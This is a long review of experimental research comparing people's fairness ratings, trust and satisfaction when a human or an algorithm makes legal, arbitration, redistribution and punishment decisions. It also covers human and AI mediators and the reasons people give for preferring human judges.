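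If replacing the human lowers the fairness rating by half a point, and a hearing and an interpretable decision each raise it by about 0.3, then an algorithm with both might be rated as fair as a human with neither. Chen and colleagues use the term *algorithmic offsetting* for adding procedural protections to an algorithm to make up for the fairness people think it lacks.

This calculation holds only if those protections raise ratings of an algorithm about as much as ratings of a human, and the first experiment left this in doubt. A hearing raised ratings of human decision-makers by 0.47 points and those of algorithms by only 0.13. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but it was consistent with the view that talking to a machine is pointless.

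So the researchers ran a second experiment in March 2021 with 5,086 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference like this if it existed. They used only the bail story because its stakes were moderate and the decision did not depend too heavily on moral judgment. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.578 points. A hearing added 0.287 points and interpretability added 0.295, almost the same as in the first experiment.

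Their regression for the effect of a hearing is:

rating = 4.592 − 0.516 × A + 0.355 × H − 0.129 × A × H

Here A is 1 if an algorithm decides and 0 if a human does, and H is 1 if John gets a hearing and 0 if he doesn't. The last term lets the effect of a hearing differ between the algorithm and the human. With no hearing, the human scores 4.59 and the algorithm scores 4.592 − 0.516, or 4.08. With a hearing, the human rises to 4.95 and the algorithm to 4.592 − 0.516 + 0.355 − 0.129, or 4.30.

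Neither a hearing nor interpretable reasoning is enough alone to raise the algorithm's fairness rating to the human's. People rate an algorithm that hears John out as less fair than a human who decides without hearing him. Similarly, an algorithm whose reasoning anyone can follow scores 4.32, while a human whose reasoning nobody can follow scores 4.60.

The evidence for offsetting comes from combining a hearing with an interpretable decision. Chen and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between an algorithm that provides both and a human who provides neither. As a rough check, the regressions imply about the following averages if the effects of the two protections simply add up.

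| | Neither protection | Hearing and interpretable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.42 | 5.12 |
| Algorithm | 3.95 | 4.43 |

The algorithm with both protections and the human with neither received almost identical ratings. Around 625 readers saw each version of the story, so the margin of error on a comparison like this is roughly 0.2 points, and any true difference is probably small.

But this compares an algorithm that holds a hearing and gives an interpretable decision with a human who does neither. When both decision-makers do these things, people rate the human about 0.7 points fairer, and when neither does, about 0.5 points fairer. The protections raise the ratings of algorithms but don't close the gap between otherwise identical human and AI procedures. The article's remark that, "all else being equal", a human procedure may seem no fairer than an algorithm's with both protections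 is therefore misleading.

The researchers' practical argument is better. Human hearings are expensive and many human decisions are made without one, whereas an algorithm might be able to hear everyone cheaply. If John's real alternatives are a human who glances at his file and an algorithm that hears him and explains its decision, then it is relevant to compare those two. The comparison is no longer relevant if the human can also be made to hear him, or to explain the decision with a flowchart.

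People may also still value a hearing less before an algorithm than before a human. In the second experiment, the benefit of a hearing was 0.36 points for the human and 0.23 for the algorithm. Chen and colleagues treat this as no discernible difference, and it isn't statistically significant on its own. However, the benefit was smaller for the algorithm in both experiments, and the average difference, weighted by precision, is about 0.17 points, which is borderline significant. People clearly see some value in a hearing before an algorithm, but whether they value it as much as one before a human is less settled than Chen and colleagues suggest. For interpretability, there is no sign of a consistent difference, because the results of the two experiments go in opposite directions.

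Offsetting through interpretability also has a drawback. If people can see exactly what would change a decision, some will change the wrong things. In the article's example, a reckless driver learns that an algorithm gives heavier fines to owners of flashy vehicles, and paints a red car black. An arbitrator deciding whether John's photographs were discoloured would be harder to manipulate this way if it looked directly at the discolouration than if it relied on something that merely tends to go with genuine complaints, such as how soon the customer wrote in.

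### Did readers believe that the algorithm was as accurate?

At least some participants doubted that the AI was as accurate as the human, so part of the gap may come from that doubt rather than from algorithm aversion. Chen and colleagues used a statistical mediation analysis of the answers from the second experiment to estimate how large that part was.

Besides accuracy, they had asked readers whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts (thoroughness), whether it had understood John's perspective (understanding), and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments (voice).

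To take invented numbers, suppose readers expect the algorithm to be right eight percentage points less often than the human. Suppose too that, among readers rating the same decision-maker, each extra percentage point of expected accuracy goes with a fairness rating 0.02 points higher. Beliefs about accuracy would then account for 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 points of the gap in fairness ratings, and something else would have to account for the rest.

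A more exact version shows where the difficulty lies. Write Y(d, m) for the rating that a reader would give to decision-maker d while holding belief m about its accuracy, and M(d) for the belief that the reader would naturally hold about d. The gap for that reader splits into two parts:

Y(AI, M(AI)) − Y(human, M(human)) = [Y(AI, M(AI)) − Y(AI, M(human))] + [Y(AI, M(human)) − Y(human, M(human))]

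The first bracket is the effect of changing someone's belief about accuracy while the decision-maker stays the same. The second is the *direct effect*, the effect of changing the decision-maker while the belief about accuracy stays the same. Both brackets contain Y(AI, M(human)), the rating someone would give after reading about an algorithm if they thought it was as accurate as they would have thought a human was. Researchers can't observe this rating in a survey, so they have to estimate it from other people's answers.

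The model put the total gap at 0.594 points, slightly more than the simple difference in averages, and divided it up like this.

| Belief | Points of the gap | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.174 | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | 0.162 | 27.3% |
| Understanding | 0.071 | 12.0% |
| Voice | 0.012 | 2.0% |

The accuracy row is the most relevant to whether people would still favour the human over an equally accurate AI. If the estimate is right, the gap would have been about 0.42 points instead of 0.59 had readers believed the two were equally accurate, so about 70% of it would remain. The shares of the gap explained by each of the four beliefs add up to roughly 71%, leaving more than a quarter unexplained. That total is only approximate because the researchers estimated each belief separately.

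Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about machines. Accuracy and thoroughness, which they call "hard" factors, account for much more of the gap than the "soft" factors of understanding and voice. People may never believe that an algorithm sympathises with them, but evidence could persuade them that it is accurate. The researchers think the gap might disappear or even reverse if algorithms demonstrably outperform judges on questions with a known right answer.

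This conclusion relies on two assumptions, which the researchers acknowledge. The first is that, after accounting for trust in legal authorities, nothing else about a reader influences both their beliefs and their fairness rating. The researchers call this assumption strong and say that data cannot verify it. A general dislike of computers would violate it, because it might lead a reader to mark the algorithm down for both accuracy and fairness, without either judgment causing the other. The second assumption is that if readers' dislike of algorithms shrinks as the belief becomes more favourable, it shrinks at the same rate for everyone, though some readers may dislike algorithms more than others.

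The first assumption is harder to accept because participants rated fairness before they answered any of the questions about beliefs. Someone who had just called the algorithm's procedure unfair may then have given it a low accuracy score to be consistent. Gibson made a similar objection to research on the Supreme Court, that a general attitude can produce the specific beliefs that are supposed to explain it. If that happened here, accuracy would account for less of the gap than the table suggests, and showing that an algorithm was accurate would do less to close it.

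A hearing raised ratings for both kinds of decision-maker, so people do care about being heard, but beliefs about voice explain only 2% of the difference between the human and the algorithm. The story stated whether John had a hearing, in the same way for both, and the question asked only about his opportunity to speak, so the answers had little room to differ. The question about understanding is closer to what Lind and Tyler meant by an authority taking a person seriously, and it accounts for six times as much of the difference. Thoroughness may not be entirely "hard" either, since a reader who doubted that the algorithm had considered all the relevant facts might have been thinking of John's family, which depended on his income.

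Finally, the analysis covers only bail decisions. People might well have firm views on whether a human or an AI more accurately predicts if a defendant will flee, and those views may not carry over to a dispute about a smudge.

### Trust, and willingness to go to court

In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin and colleagues (2023) asked people to imagine that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce, then questioned them about the decision-maker before any decision was made. Some participants learned that an experienced judge from the local court would resolve the case. Others learned about a fully automated AI system, new but in use for some time, that applied the legislation and case law. The researchers ran one experiment with 608 Americans and a second, preregistered one with 1,214, recruiting both groups on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

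Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable the judge seemed, and the average of these four ratings was the measure of trust. The human judge averaged 6.64 and the algorithm 5.71 in the first experiment, and 6.58 and 5.65 in the second. Participants also rated, on an eleven-point scale, how likely they would be to submit their case. Here the human averaged 8.39 and the algorithm 5.61 in the first experiment, and 8.30 and 5.36 in the second.

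In the second experiment, trust in the judge fell by 0.53 standard deviations and willingness to use the court fell by 1.04. Both drops are larger than the fairness gap in the bail experiment, which was about a third of a standard deviation. Since willingness fell about twice as much as trust, fairness ratings may not reliably predict what people will do.

Participants expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper than a human judge, but were still much less willing to submit their case to it. This also goes against the assumption that people will accept a less trusted judge to save time and money. Yalcin and colleagues conclude that policymakers should expect resistance, and that access to justice could suffer if people avoid the courts. But participants were only guessing about speed and cost, and were not offered a specific choice, such as a decision next week for $50 or one next year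 for $5,000.

These experiments are weaker evidence than the camera and bail stories about how people rate an *equally accurate* AI. Yalcin and colleagues never told participants that the algorithm decided as well as the judge. They described an "experienced" judge and a "new" system, and people might reasonably prefer experience. The participants also did not know whether they would win, and they had not been through any procedure. As with court-ordered arbitration, people who are reluctant to use a procedure may not rate it poorly after going through it.

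The researchers also varied the difficulty of the divorce. Some participants read about a straightforward split, others about a technically difficult one with a mortgage, an inheritance and unequal shares of the property, and others about an emotionally difficult one involving a spouse with mental health problems. In both experiments, people trusted the algorithm less in the emotionally difficult divorce than in the simple one. Technical difficulty did not significantly reduce their trust. The emotional effect was tiny compared with the overall preference for the human, and the researchers did not find it in people's willingness to submit the case. Its small size may explain why Chen and colleagues, whose first experiment spread 1,710 people over 24 versions, could not tell whether the fairness gap depended on the kind of case.

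### Replications in 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest replication, by three of the original authors and two new colleagues. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants again evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions and rated machines as less fair than humans. The article mainly studies a hybrid procedure, in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. This procedure eliminated the gap.

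An earlier version of the study, with more than 4,800 observations, found a significantly smaller gap among Black participants than among White ones, though Black participants also favoured human courts, according to a seminar abstract from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025). The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that a separate American study by Kim and Peng (2024) found a general aversion to AI judges, whom people saw as riskier and less permissible, but that ethnic and racial minorities approved of them more than the majority did. Because the preference varies with people's background, and perhaps with their experience of human courts, it is hard to attribute to a quality unique to human judges.

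A smaller study from a different team found the same gap. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people to evaluate a legal decision and varied only what they were told about who had made it. When told it came from an AI judge, people rated the decision lower on both procedural fairness and *interactional* fairness, which concerns how a decision-maker treats and informs the people affected. They rated hybrid decisions much like human ones.

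*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025), an experiment from Japan, seems at first to contradict these findings. Participants acted as lay judges, who in Japan decide verdicts and sentences together with professional judges. They read about a woman who had strangled her husband. In one version he had regularly beaten her, and in the other he was chronically ill and she was fed up with him. A veteran judge and an AI then gave conflicting recommendations, one for prison and one for a suspended sentence, and participants chose a sentence on an eight-point scale between the two.

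Participants' sentences were not detectably harsher when the judge, rather than the AI, recommended prison, as they should have been if participants gave the judge more weight. Participants were clearly paying attention to the facts, because they were much more lenient towards the abused wife (3.43 against 5.20). A second experiment, about a man who had killed his terminally ill mother, also found no detectable difference. The researchers had expected people to side with the judge when the defendant deserved sympathy.

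The first of these experiments excluded 948 of its 1,735 participants for failing at least one attention check, but the remaining 787 were enough to detect a fairly small effect. A better explanation for the difference from the American results is that Watamura and colleagues asked a different question. Their AI gave advice while the participants made the decision, and the study did not ask anyone how fair the procedure was. Somebody can find an algorithm's opinion as useful as a judge's and still object to being judged by it, which would also fit the higher ratings for hybrid procedures.

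In all of these experiments, people judged an AI from a description, without having to argue with it. Other research has used a conversational system as the judge. In *Judge AI*, for example, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a simulated war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied the precedent regardless of sympathy, which is legally irrelevant but swayed the human judges.

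This shows how a language model decides but doesn't measure what anyone thought of it. If the standard is applying the law, this is the kind of evidence that Chen and colleagues expected to narrow the gap. But a defendant might see the same behaviour as proof that the machine could not understand their situation, and so find it less fair.

Watamura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that comes closest to testing a judge that engages with the parties. People who watched clips of a trial trusted a robot judge that showed empathy towards the defendant as much as they trusted a human one, and were equally willing to accept its sentence. John's computer in 2020 could only write down what he said. An arbitrator that asked him to photograph the lens again in better light, and then told him what it saw, might do more to persuade him that it had considered all the facts. Its replies would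 also let him notice when it had missed his point.

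## What happens when people take part in the procedure themselves?

Chen and colleagues found that readers of stories like John's rate a human's procedure about half a point fairer than an algorithm's. But people with their own money at stake don't necessarily avoid algorithms. In the most informative experiment, participants chose an algorithm almost two-thirds of the time, but then rated decisions slightly higher when a human had made them. That experiment was about dividing earnings, and a similar one was about fines, so neither involved two people arguing over who was right.

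### Reading about a dispute and having one

Readers of the camera story lose nothing when the arbitrator refuses John's refund. They read only a few paragraphs, and whether a human or an algorithm decided is one of the few details that stand out. A real buyer would have much more to react to, especially losing $2,500, so the kind of arbitrator might matter less to them.

It might also matter more. If Lind and Tyler are right that people look to a procedure for signs of respect, then readers are badly placed to judge, because nobody is showing them respect or disrespect. Reading that a computer transcribed John's testimony is different from explaining your own complaint to a computer and wondering whether what you said affected the decision.

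Readers also haven't been through the procedure. Aversion to an AI arbitrator could fade with experience, as dislike of court-ordered arbitration may, or it could grow.

Experiments in which participants can win or lose money can help to settle this, but the two on earnings and fines never let them put their case to the decision-maker. These experiments therefore test how people react when a machine decides about them, but not how they react when they also get a hearing, which mattered so much to litigants.

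### Choosing who divides the money

Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan ran the experiment in *Ruled by Robots* online, with 212 people from the University of Hamburg's pool of volunteers, nearly all of them students. Twenty acted as decision-makers. The other 192 earned tokens they could later exchange for cash, and then either one of the decision-makers or an algorithm redistributed the tokens.

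They earned the tokens by luck (a coin toss), by effort (counting the zeros in grids of ones and zeros under time pressure) and by talent (solving a puzzle from an intelligence test). Each kind of token would be worth between one and six cents, but nobody knew the exact values yet, so participants had reason to care about all three kinds.

The researchers then paired the participants and showed them what each had earned. Both said whether they wanted a human or an algorithm to redistribute the pair's tokens, and if they disagreed, one of their choices was picked at random. For each kind of token, the decision-maker could leave the tokens as they were, split them evenly or give them all to one person. Participants did this six times with different partners, and their pay depended on one of the six decisions, picked at random. They earned €8.72 on average for 45 minutes.

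The human decision-maker was a stranger who received a flat €10 and was told only to "make a fair decision". The algorithm imitated the answers to a survey in which 506 people from the UK and Germany had said how they would divide the tokens. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other had earned none, 76.48% of respondents left the tokens alone and 21.94% split them equally, so the algorithm made those choices with the same probabilities. Participants learned that it would apply several hundred people's views about what was fair, but didn't learn the details.

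Participants chose the algorithm in 733 of 1,152 choices (64%). The 192 participants made six choices each, but the majority is too large to attribute to chance even if each person's six choices are counted as one.

Chugunova and Luhan expected people to prefer the human decision-maker unless they had reason to fear bias. To give them a reason, the researchers asked everyone which of two paintings they preferred and revealed the answers in some sessions, since even a trivial grouping like this can lead people to favour their own side. People chose the algorithm 63.3% of the time when the answers stayed secret and 63.9% when they were revealed. However, the revealed answers gave people only a weak reason to fear bias, and the human decision-makers did not in fact favour those who shared their taste.

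Participants who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human decision-maker. They may have hoped that a person would recognise what they had earned, but the human decision-makers tended to share tokens more equally than the survey respondents whose answers the algorithm copied.

The experiment is a flawed test of attitudes to machines, because the algorithm represented hundreds of people and the human was only one. Participants might have chosen the algorithm because they trusted a crowd more than a stranger. Chugunova and Luhan reply that most real algorithms draw on large amounts of data, while many real decisions are made by one person. They also found that participants' attitude to risk had no relation to their choice, which suggests that participants weren't just avoiding the risk of a stranger with unusual views. But a person can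 respect majority opinion without being cautious about risk. A human who had to follow the same survey would have been a cleaner comparison.

### Choosing a procedure and being satisfied with it

Participants saw the decisions and learned who or what made each one only after making all six choices. They then rated how happy they were with each decision and how fair it was, on seven-point scales. Chugunova and Luhan compared each person's ratings across the six decisions and estimated how much various features of a decision raised or lowered those ratings, holding the other features constant.

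| Feature of the decision | Fairness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| A human made it | +0.24 | +0.25 |
| The participant lost tokens overall | −0.90 | −0.52 |
| It followed no consistent principle | −1.38 | −0.78 |
| The participant had chosen this kind of decision-maker | +0.04 | −0.02 |

Losing tokens lowered fairness ratings almost four times as much as having an algorithm decide. Vignette experiments can't measure the effect of losing, because their participants only read about a decision and lose nothing themselves.

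Inconsistency had the largest effect. Participants objected strongly to decisions that followed no recognisable principle, but they didn't rate a decision lower for following a different principle from their own. Splitting everything equally follows a recognisable principle, as does splitting the winnings from the coin toss while letting people keep what they earned by effort and talent. A decision was inconsistent if it split the earnings from effort but let the winner of the coin toss keep everything.

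The algorithm made inconsistent decisions 13% of the time, compared with 3% for the humans, because it drew separately from the survey answers for each kind of token. This inconsistency would have lowered its average fairness rating by about 0.14 points (ten percentage points multiplied by 1.38), on top of the quarter-point penalty in the table. Participants marked down inconsistency about equally in humans and algorithms, so an algorithm designed to be consistent should be able to avoid this part of the penalty.

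The remaining quarter-point difference is weak evidence that people find human decisions fairer. It just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In an analysis that added participants who had no say over who decided, it shrank to 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. The difference in satisfaction does pass the threshold, so the experiment's best-supported finding is that people were slightly more satisfied with a decision when a human had made it.

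People mostly chose the algorithm and then liked its decisions less. These findings are compatible because people finished choosing before they saw any decisions, so they had no chance to change their minds. The choice also shows whom people would trust with a decision they can't foresee, while the rating shows how they feel about a decision they already have. Disappointment among people who wanted a human and got an algorithm doesn't explain this difference, since getting the decision-maker they had chosen made no difference to people's ratings.

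Tyler, Lind and Huo argue that preferences change because people choose with the result in mind and later judge how the authority treated them. This explanation fits only partly here, because the human decision-makers in Hamburg never spoke to anyone, so people had no polite or careful treatment to appreciate. Chugunova and Luhan speculate that people may give a human credit for good intentions, which an algorithm doesn't have.

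Revealing the choice of paintings, which made bias possible, didn't change which arbitrator participants chose. It did lower their ratings of fairness and satisfaction by about a third of a point, so they had noticed the risk and disliked it.

Having a choice had no detectable effect on people's satisfaction. In extra sessions, participants had either a human or an algorithm imposed on them, and their ratings of the decisions were similar to those in the main experiment. If this holds for arbitration, letting John pick the arbitrator he prefers, human or AI, might not make him any happier about losing. It may not hold, because John would have far more at stake than a few euros and already resents having arbitration forced on him.

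When AI only gives advice, people can also prefer it without changing what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 600 people. A quarter of them acted as advisers, and the rest decided how much of a possible lottery win to donate. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a human adviser and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those who had an adviser whether it was a person or an AI. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to donate. A company that found its customers liked an AI arbitrator would still have to check whether they complied with its awards.

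The Hamburg participants were not in a dispute. Neither person in a pair had accused the other, asked for the other's tokens or offered evidence, and reasonable people could disagree about the right division. Whether John's lens has a smudge is a question of fact, and he believes he knows the answer. People may be happy for an algorithm to apply a popular idea of fairness to their earnings but unwilling to let it decide whether they are telling the truth.

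### Punishment by a person or a computer

In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) studied people who had broken a rule and could choose who would punish them. The punisher's role is closer to that of a judge passing sentence than to that of an arbitrator deciding a claim.

Participants played in groups of five. Four received 200 points each and decided how many to put into a group fund, and the fifth was an outside observer. Before any punishment, each contributor earned:

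earnings = 200 − own contribution + 0.5 × the group's total contributions

Each point put into the fund returns half a point to each of the four people, including the contributor. Each person ends up with 400 points if all four contribute everything, and keeps 200 if nobody contributes. The group does best when everyone contributes everything, but each person does better by keeping their own points, whatever the others do.

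To counter this temptation, the experiment required punishment for anyone who contributed less than the full 200. These people then chose whether the computer or the human observer would punish them. Participants played 20 rounds, each time in a new group, and one round counted for payment. Locci and Massoni ran three versions, which differed in how the punisher set the penalty.

| Version | Computer | Human observer | Penalty for contributing 100 |
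|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | Applies the scale | Applies the same scale | 95 points |
| Two scales | Picks one at random | Chooses one | 95 or 150 points |
| Unknown scale | Deducts an undisclosed amount | Deducts an undisclosed amount | Not announced |

Rule-breakers preferred the computer when they had held back a lot and didn't know how severe the penalty would be. People who have taken advantage of a group may well expect an angry response from a human, so this preference need not mean that they thought more highly of computers. The computer was equally likely to pick either of two scales, so someone who contributed 100 points could expect to lose (95 + 150) / 2 = 122.5 points on average if it punished them. They would expect to lose more with the observer only if they thought the observer was more likely than not to pick the harsher scale.

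If arbitration works the same way, parties with weak cases might be keener on AI arbitrators than parties with strong cases are, if they expect a human to be less forgiving. The popularity of an AI arbitration service would then be hard to interpret, since its users might have chosen it because of what they had done. But the comparison is loose, because nobody could argue with the punisher and everyone already knew how much each person had contributed.

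The observers were usually reluctant to let the computer punish in their place, but they were more willing when they could not choose the size of the punishment.

Participants mostly rated punishments from the computer and the observer as equally fair. But when there were two scales, they rated a mild penalty as fairer if the observer had chosen it than if the computer had picked it at random. They also rated the observer's mild penalty as fairer than those in the other versions, where the observer had no choice or participants couldn't see the choice. People seem to have given the observer credit for visibly deciding against a harsher penalty. They rated severe penalties similarly regardless of who imposed them.

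People rated only the punisher they had picked, so this result is less certain than one from random assignment. Someone who chose the observer may have been hoping for mercy and so been especially pleased to get it. Still, the result suggests one advantage a human arbitrator might have over an AI. A party who loses on most points but gets a small concession could see it as goodwill if it came from a person, but as a calculation if it came from a machine.

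In Locci and Massoni's experiment, people contributed an average of 166 points with a fixed scale, 159 with two scales and 160 with an unknown scale, but these differences were not statistically significant. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, people were about 18 percentage points more likely to hold something back with two scales than with an unknown one. Neither result shows whether people obey a human more readily than a machine, because both punishers were available in every version and people chose between them only after contributing. To test that, researchers would have to tell some groups in advance that a human would punish them and others that a computer would.

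People may also favour automatic punishment because they don't want to punish others themselves. Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2023) reported laboratory evidence that people are reluctant to punish each other when they can't be sure who did what. This reluctance may lead them to prefer enforcement by rules and algorithms, even when the central authority is just as likely to be wrong about the facts. Participants chose between a formal system and punishing each other. Arbitration doesn't offer that choice, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would prefer a human arbitrator or an AI.

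### Arguing over a refund

The experiment that most resembles John's dispute used AI as a mediator. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 Americans each played an online seller. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believed the wrong one had arrived and wanted a refund. The seller said the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer in every dispute so that the seller would face enough anger to make mediation useful.

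Before they began, sellers divided 100 points between the refund, the two reviews and the apologies to show what they cared about most. They could earn up to $3 extra for an agreement that gave them what they wanted, and nothing extra if either side walked away. Some had no mediator, some had a human mediator recruited from the same website, and some had an AI mediator running on GPT-5 models. The human and AI mediators had the same instructions and could see both sides' priorities.

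Talks failed in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. With only 50 to 59 disputes in each group, chance could easily produce these differences. By a rough calculation from these figures, the AI's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 30 percentage points lower than the human mediators' to 8 points higher.

The AI mediator did better on other measures. It proposed a trade-off at 38% of the points where it could have stepped in, compared with 7% for human mediators. For example, it might suggest either a full refund if the buyer paid to return the jersey, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it. A typical human mediator only told the parties that both would have to compromise. When the two sides had different priorities, and so had more to gain from a trade, sellers earned more with the AI mediator than with a human.

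Sellers' messages also became less negative after the AI intervened, but did not change significantly after a human did. To check whether people were calming down anyway, Hale and Gratch had a model mark where it would have intervened in disputes without a mediator, and found no significant drop in negativity at those points. The measure of negativity is less reliable. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human readers' moderately well for anger (a correlation of .58) but hardly at all for sadness and fear (.10 and .03), which are also part of the measure.

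The human mediators were novices, so the study doesn't show that AI would outperform professionals. It also can't show how people react to knowing that their mediator is a machine, because participants learned which of the others were AI only after the dispute ended. The researchers didn't compare sellers' views of how fair the procedure was. The results show how well AI mediates when people judge it by its messages, whereas the camera story tests how people judge a decision-maker by its label.

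Success in mediation might not carry over to arbitration, because people may welcome a machine's suggestions but object to its orders. *Can computers be fair?* (Sela, 2018) compared software and humans in both online mediation and online arbitration, so its design can separate reactions to suggestions from reactions to orders. It measured disputants' experience of procedural justice with a questionnaire made for online dispute resolution. All four procedures took place online, so a preference for meeting face to face could not explain a preference for the human. But the study predates today's conversational AI, which can question the parties about their evidence and respond to what they say.

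No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have let disputants with money at stake choose between a human and an AI arbitrator, or recorded whether they obeyed an AI's award. Recent studies have given AI other roles. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), for instance, had participants exchange offers with either another person or a GPT-based agent. Researchers could let people accept an AI's award or demand a trial, as litigants can in court-ordered arbitration, so that their choice would have consequences for them.

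## Why do people prefer a human?

People prefer a human partly because they expect a machine to miss things that matter, and partly for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The first kind of reason is *instrumental* and the second is *intrinsic*. Suppose John knew that a human arbitrator and an algorithm would reach the same decision about his camera. If he had wanted the human only to avoid mistakes, he would stop caring which of them decided. If he still wanted the human, he would have an intrinsic reason.

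Research on this question has focused on three complaints about machines: they reduce people to numbers, have no mind, and can't make exceptions. The main experiments all predate ChatGPT, and none was about arbitration or let participants converse with the machine.

### Reduced to a number

People who complain that an algorithm treats them as numbers may mean that it ignores qualities that are hard to measure, such as leadership or good intentions. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) tested this in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, with five studies of algorithms that evaluate employees. In the first, 199 online participants read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff. They rated the decision 0.7 points less fair on a seven-point scale when an algorithm made it than when managers did.

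Participants thought the algorithm took leadership, attitude and potential into account less than the managers did, but took measures such as hours worked into account just as much. They guessed that it considered more factors overall, about 7.5 compared with 6 for the managers.

These were guesses, so a general dislike of algorithms could have produced them. In the second study, Newman and colleagues dealt with this by telling people what the decision-maker would consider. They surveyed 1,654 employees of a large private university, who already knew that some personnel practices would change. The employees read about a new process in which either a human resources team or an algorithm would decide on promotions, layoffs and pay. The decision-maker would consider either numbers, such as hours worked and project completion rates, or qualities, such as leadership and potential for growth.

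Using an algorithm instead of a team lowered fairness ratings by 0.17 points, and considering numbers instead of qualities lowered them by 0.28. The two penalties added up, so employees rated an algorithm that considered qualities about as highly as a human team that considered only numbers. The averages imply a 0.11-point lead for the algorithm, which could easily be chance. Replacing software with people who consider the same numbers might therefore raise fairness ratings very little.

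However, the algorithm that considered qualities still scored lower than the team that did. If ignoring such qualities were the algorithm's only fault, this gap should have disappeared. Either the employees didn't believe the description or they had some other objection.

Newman and colleagues think people doubt that an algorithm can use this kind of information even when it has it, and their last study supports this. In it, 213 students prepared for a five-minute video interview that they thought could get them onto a shortlist for jobs. All were told whether a human or an algorithm would score the video, and some were also told what the evaluator would look for, such as past accomplishments, vocabulary and tone of voice. The extra detail made the human's evaluation seem fairer, but not the algorithm's.

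On this account the complaint is instrumental, because people think the algorithm works from a less complete picture of them and so judges them less accurately. But Newman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people also found the algorithm disrespectful. In one study they asked whether the process would make people feel reduced to a number. Someone who says yes could be objecting to the loss of information, to being insulted, or to both.

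The insult is easier to see in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), which reports interviews with 19 people in a British city. They thought aloud about invented cases in which a predictive scoring model had, for example, refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance. One participant objected that the system was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Another thought it might be unfair to judge a man by comparing him with others, because "he isn't the same person". A more accurate model wouldn't answer this objection, because it would still predict one person's behaviour from other people's.

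Not everyone objected to being judged by a computer. One participant understood why a young man couldn't get cheap insurance, because young men have more accidents, and found it hard to call a computer fair or unfair when it only does what it is programmed to do. But in a follow-up survey of 325 people, those who thought the process was fair also tended to think that the person deserved the outcome (a correlation of .69). A 2001 meta-analysis of research in workplaces and other institutions found a corresponding correlation of .48, so people seem to apply familiar ideas of justice to algorithms.

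Binns and colleagues didn't include human decision-makers for comparison, so their interviews can't show that people object more to machines. An insurance clerk who uses a table of accident rates also reduces customers to percentages. The objection to being reduced to a percentage applies less to a dispute like John's, in which the arbitrator decides whether there is a smudge on a particular lens. It would apply if the software gave John's account less weight because customers with a similar purchase history often make false claims.

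### No mind

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray argue that people want moral decisions to come from a mind that can both think and feel. In one of their experiments, about 240 North Americans read that either a state committee or a supercomputer called CompNet would decide which prisoners to release on parole. Participants then rated how acceptable this was, from 1 to 5, and to what extent the decision-maker could think and feel.

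| | Committee | CompNet |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable as decision-maker | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Ability to think | 3.88 | 2.73 |
| Ability to feel | 3.70 | 1.20 |

Participants believed CompNet could think to some extent but could hardly feel at all. In a mediation analysis, these beliefs together accounted for about 60% of the gap in acceptability. The analysis has the same weakness as the one by Chen and colleagues, because the beliefs were not randomly assigned.

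The story also favoured the committee, which included legal and mental health experts, while CompNet was a machine for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making". Participants read that parole depends partly on the prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony, which are hard to assess without understanding feelings. Some of them may have wanted a decision-maker that could feel for an instrumental reason, because they thought it would make better parole decisions.

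Another experiment in the same article better isolates the effect of being able to think and feel, because the decision-maker was always human. Bigman and Gray described a colonel who had to decide on a risky drone strike, and varied both abilities. People found it more acceptable for him to decide when he was good at thinking (3.27 against 2.71) and when he had a high capacity for feeling (3.24 against 2.76).

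Seeming to have feelings doesn't necessarily make a machine more acceptable. Bigman and Gray tested this with recordings of HealthComp, a computer that had to decide whether a child should have risky surgery. In one recording it had a flat voice and said it had no emotions, and in the other it had an expressive voice and claimed to have them. The expressive version was not significantly more acceptable (2.43 against 2.29).

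Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with apparent feelings unsettles people, which could cancel out any benefit. The test was also weak. Participants who heard the expressive version still rated its ability to feel at only 1.95 out of 5, so most apparently didn't believe it had feelings. They also heard only a recording, and a system that responded to their own distress might be more convincing.

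Some evidence suggests that people respect the moral judgment of conversational AI. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that people saw a language model's moral expertise as comparable to an expert ethicist's. But people can think a system is knowledgeable about ethics without agreeing to let it decide.

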